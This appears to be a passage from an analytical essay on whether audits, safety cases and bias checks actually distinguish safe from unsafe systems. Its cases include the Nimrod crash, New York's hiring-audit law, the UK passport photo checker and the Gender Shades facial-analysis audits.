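A regulator with the power to reject bad assurance cases would still have to be able to recognise them. Audits, impact assessments and every other required step also have to distinguish good systems from bad ones. Passing a step is evidence that a system is safe only if unsafe systems fail it more often than safe ones do, and how strong that evidence is depends on how much more often they fail.

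### How much a pass is worth

Suppose 100 of 200 systems are safe, and an audit passes 90% of the safe ones and 70% of the unsafe ones. Then 90 safe systems and 70 unsafe ones pass, so the chance that a system with a pass is safe is:

90 / (90 + 70) ≈ 56%

Before the audit it was 50%. A failure is more informative, because only 10 of the 40 systems that fail are safe, or 25%.

The table shows what happens if unsafe systems pass more or less often. The starting chance stays at 50%, and 90% of safe systems still pass.

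| Unsafe systems that pass | Chance that a system with a pass is safe |
|---|---|
| 90% | 50% |
| 70% | 56% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 1% | 99% |

Repeating a weak audit is a slow way to find out whether a system is safe. If safe systems pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones pass 70% of the time, a system that initially seemed as likely to be safe as unsafe would have to pass nine independent audits before anyone could be 90% sure it was safe. Audits that all rely on the same documents are not independent.

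Even when passing an audit is only weak evidence that a system is safe, the audit can still do good, because owners may fix faults while they prepare for it. If they repaired 30 of the 100 unsafe systems, 65% of all systems would be safe, compared with about 70% of those that passed. Most of the benefit would come from the repairs. A process can therefore help by sorting good systems from bad ones or by improving the bad ones, and evidence that it does one doesn't show that it does the other.

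Nobody seems to have measured whether following the process makes a facial recognition system safer or fairer. Kim and colleagues, who designed the outside assessment that grades both process and outcomes, rely on the "widely accepted premise" that design and governance affect how a system behaves, rather than trying to show that a better process causes better outcomes. They accept that testing that premise properly would take long studies in several fields. The premise is plausible, but the available evidence is mostly individual cases, many from outside policing.

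### When the safety case is only paperwork

The best-known failure of a safety case is that of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a surveillance plane. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably reached an exposed hot-air pipe. The danger had been part of the design for decades.

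BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence team had finished a safety case for the plane the year before the crash. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified without making this clear to its customer. An independent adviser supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports. Almost everyone assumed that a plane with thirty years of service must be safe, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

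This is strong evidence that a safety case can pass every formal stage and still be nearly worthless. But Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the crash. He wanted shorter documents, written by people who knew the aircraft, and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to read unclear evidence the same way, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson would instead ask engineers to work out how the system could cause harm. For a police camera, that might mean paying a separate team to try to cause as many wrongful stops as possible in a staged trial.

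Recording defeaters partly answers this objection, because it forces the writers to look for doubts. It works less well if the people who choose which doubts to record also want to launch the system.

In the 1990s Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made the broader criticism that as audits spread through British public life, auditors increasingly checked an organisation's own system of checks rather than the work itself. In facial recognition, an inspector might confirm that a supervisor signed a form saying a reviewer had compared two faces, without looking at the faces. Power also argued that organisations reshape their work to make it easy to audit, which can improve the records without improving the work.

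Auditors check controls because nobody can recheck every payment in a large company or every search in a police force. The ICO's "reasonable" rating of the Metropolitan Police, for example, applied to its controls. This is a sensible shortcut if someone has shown that the controls work, but police forces have seldom shown this for their main control, the human reviewer.

### New York's hiring audits

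New York City has run something close to a large trial of compulsory bias audits. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to choose staff must have an independent auditor test the tools every year for race and gender bias. They must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. However, the law sets no limit on how biased a tool can be, so an employer can publish an audit that shows severe bias and keep using the tool.

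Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. They found reports for fewer than 5% of the employers, but the rest did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that play a large part in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Someone who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is ignoring the law, has no such tool, or believes that its tool is exempt.

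Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for all public audit reports on hiring tools up to early November 2024 and found 44, covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had one, although nearly all use hiring software. Consumer Reports' *New Research* suggests that employers may be publishing favourable audits and withholding bad ones. If so, the public reports make hiring tools look fairer than they are, and a good report is weak evidence about tools in general.

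Even the published audits may be hard to compare. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The city did not check very hard either. In December 2025 the state's chief auditor called its enforcement "ineffective", according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the city's agency found one problem among 32 companies where state auditors found 17 possible ones. If all 17 were real, the city's review caught about 6% of them, and passing it gave a company almost no evidence that it complied.

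This is good evidence that a duty with a vague scope and weak enforcement produces few audits. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of doing a bias audit, because hardly anyone has followed audited tools to see whether they became fairer.

### A fault that the process found

The UK's online passport photo checker failed differently, since its developers did find the fault. The tool, which the Home Office launched in 2016, checks whether an uploaded photo meets the passport rules, such as having a closed mouth and a plain expression, but does not identify anyone.

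The Home Office tested its passport facial recognition check with people from a wide range of ethnic groups, and launched it even though some of those with very light or very dark skin struggled to provide an acceptable photo. In 2019, after a freedom of information request, it explained that "the overall performance was judged sufficient to deploy", according to the BBC's *Passport facial recognition checks fail to work with dark skin*.

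An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 40% of photos from a group that makes up 5% of applicants, and 10% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 11.5%, only 1.5 percentage points higher than if the group's rate were also 10%.

The BBC later measured the problem itself. It fed the checker 1,130 photos of politicians from around the world, all of which met the passport rules, so every "poor quality" verdict was a mistake. The BBC's *UK passport photo checker shows bias against dark-skinned women* (2020) gives the results:

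| Group | Good photos that the checker rated poor |
|---|---|
| Dark-skinned women | 22% |
| Dark-skinned men | 15% |
| Light-skinned women | 14% |
| Light-skinned men | 9% |

A researcher at the Alan Turing Institute reproduced the findings. Elaine Owusu, a student in London, told the BBC that the checker had wrongly classified her mouth as open in five photos. She got one accepted by adding a note that her mouth was closed.

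The passport office did not fix the problem quickly after it became public. In February 2020 the office confirmed that its supplier had updated the algorithm to deal with it. About a year later the office had still not installed the update, according to Biometric Update's *UK still to apply updates to biased biometric passport scanning software*. In a later parliamentary answer, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, the government defended the checker as the product of "extensive testing" but gave no error rates for different groups.

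The harm was modest compared with a wrongful arrest, because applicants could override the verdict. But Leslie worries about a "gateway attitude", in which an organisation that tolerates a known bias in a minor tool goes on to tolerate it in more serious ones. There is some support for this worry. Wilding and Boffey reported that police lobbied to keep a search setting they knew was biased. JURIST's *Rights group warns against UK facial age estimation plans for asylum process* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Martha Dark of the campaign group Foxglove, who opposes the plans, accused the government of pressing ahead with facial age estimation for asylum seekers although its own documents showed that the tools often mistook children for adults.

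In the passport case, the Home Office needed a rule, set in advance, about how large a difference between groups would delay the launch. More research before launch would probably not have helped.

### What companies did after a public audit

The best evidence that an audit can change a system comes from commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photo. In their 2018 study Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ on photos of members of parliament from several countries. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018.

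Raji and Buolamwini (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
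|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three audited companies released new versions within about seven months. For darker-skinned women, errors fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points.

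Software was improving quickly in those years, so some of this might have happened without the audit, and there are no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos to show how fast they were improving. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates. *Saving Face* (2020) later tested photos of celebrities and found gaps of only 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, which Raji and Buolamwini had also named by then. The gap was 19.1 points for Clarifai, which neither audit had covered. The photos differed from those in the earlier tests and there were few companies, but being named seems to have made a difference.

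*Saving Face* also suggests that companies may improve only on the task that outsiders test. Guessing gender is a different task from finding a person in a gallery, so these results cannot show that the same companies' search software became fairer. In a 2019 test of 189 algorithms, most from other companies, NIST found that some wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as White ones.

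Supporters of process duties should also be careful about claiming this success, because Buolamwini and Gebru produced outcome evidence. They measured errors from outside and published them, without inspecting any logs, minutes or training records.

### Records that outsiders can use

Defenders of process duties reply that most systems are harder for outsiders to test than these products. Anyone could pay to use IBM's software and test it, but a member of the public can't run searches on the Police National Database. For systems like that, somebody has to require the owner to allow testing and to keep the records that make the results meaningful.

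This reply has some support. The process duty in *Bridges* gave British police forces a reason to measure bias, and Detroit could review old cases because it had logged its searches. Even the passport checker supports it to some extent, because journalists learned of the problem by requesting the Home Office's own user research.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms. In 24 of them, at least one owner abandoned the system. Records helped several of the campaigns. In Pittsburgh, students used a public records request to show that the city had introduced a predictive policing system without meaningful consultation. Where records were missing, campaigners had to create their own. In Missouri, for example, legal aid groups and researchers had nurses fill in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate what a proposed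 home-care algorithm would do.

Owners usually acted only after criticism became public, and the researchers found that widely seen criticism was much more likely to get a timely answer. Oregon's human services department stopped using a tool to screen child welfare calls a few weeks after the Associated Press reported on a similar one. Courts could force an unwilling owner to stop, but they took years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement over cuts to home care.

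Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public documents, so their sample probably exaggerates how often publicity matters. An agency that quietly dropped a bad system after an internal review would probably not appear in the sample. They also found that most owners did not correct the decisions their abandoned systems had already influenced. An audit that ends the use of a faulty search tool may therefore do nothing for people who are already suspects because of that tool.

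### What separates the audits that changed something

Four features come up repeatedly: whether the auditor is independent, what the auditor can see, whether the results are public, and whether anyone can stop the system.

| Check | Independent? | Access | Public results? | Power to stop use? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod safety case | Barely | Full | No | Yes | No repair before the crash |
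| New York hiring audits | Partly | Varies | Few | No | Little visible change |
| Passport checker research | No | Full | Only on request | Yes | Launch despite the fault |
| Gender Shades | Yes | Same as a customer's | Yes, with names | No | Fewer errors within months |
| Robert Williams's lawsuit | Yes | Case files and testimony | Mostly | Yes, through a court | Binding rules for police |

Owners' checks of their own systems achieved little, even though the owners had full access and could stop the systems. The two checks that clearly changed something were both independent and public. Five well-known cases cannot show which feature matters most, but there are reasons to think each one helps.

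Independent testing matters partly because a system's owner can choose a flattering measure. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women after its update, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers that its software gave with at least 99% confidence. Neither figure was false, but a customer who used every answer would have seen an error rate closer to 17%.

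Hiring an outside firm does not guarantee independence. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, examined audit duties in European and British laws on online platforms. They warn that traditional auditing firms may turn audits into a standard product, and that subcontracting and tight deadlines may weaken them further. The EU's law on platforms also lets regulators require the largest companies to give data to approved academic researchers. Police forces could offer similar access under strict privacy rules, and researchers whose careers depend on publishing would have less reason than a hired firm to keep quiet about a bad result.

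Publication probably puts more pressure on companies than on public bodies. IBM's customers could switch to Microsoft, but someone who needs a British passport can't apply to another government, and nobody chooses which police force scans them. This may be why three companies updated their software within months while the passport office left an available update uninstalled for about a year. Public bodies do sometimes respond to pressure, as when British exam boards withdrew grades set by an algorithm in 2020, but those grades affected students across the country at once, while wrongful matches happen to one person at a time.

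An independent, public audit of police facial recognition may therefore not be enough unless someone can act on its findings. A regulator could require a force to suspend a product if its result on an agreed test exceeds an agreed limit. Auditors could also replace the guessed 90% and 70% in the opening example with measured figures by occasionally testing themselves on systems with known faults and counting how many of those systems they passed.

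### Accurate, documented and still unjustified?

People could still object to a police force scanning everyone in the high street, even if the force had excellent logs, well-tested officers, equal error rates and a published assurance case. Johnson and colleagues point out that more effective surveillance can still violate civil rights.

McGregor (2018), in *Accountability for Governance Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, shares Leslie's concern that safeguards tend to take a technology's adoption for granted. People then ask how to keep a human involved and overlook how the human's job has changed. An officer who is formally free to overrule an alert may be reluctant to do so if it means having to explain why. McGregor also worries that police who rely heavily on predictive tools will talk less to the public, and that buying technology may take money from other work. These problems would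 not show up as errors in the software.

McGregor argues that a public body would have to publicly justify changing its methods this much if the change involved no new technology. She thinks the best time to challenge such a choice is beforehand, but opportunities usually come later, when only the safeguards are open to discussion.

Defenders can answer that a good process includes that choice. McGregor herself wants more accountability, with decisions to adopt a technology open to consultation and review. Required steps can also give opponents a chance to object. In Brooklyn, the landlord of the Atlantic Plaza Towers needed a state agency's permission to install facial recognition at the entrances, so the tenants could object to the agency. They organised with the help of lawyers, and the landlord dropped the plan in 2019 without the tenants having to prove that the software was inaccurate.

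Approval is evidence that a use of facial recognition is justified only if the process can also end in refusal. If officials approve every proposal, justified or not, their approval doesn't help distinguish the justified ones. Similarly, an audit that passes safe and unsafe systems equally often is no evidence of safety. A police force could make its approvals easier to judge by publishing how many proposed deployments its senior officers refused, and why.
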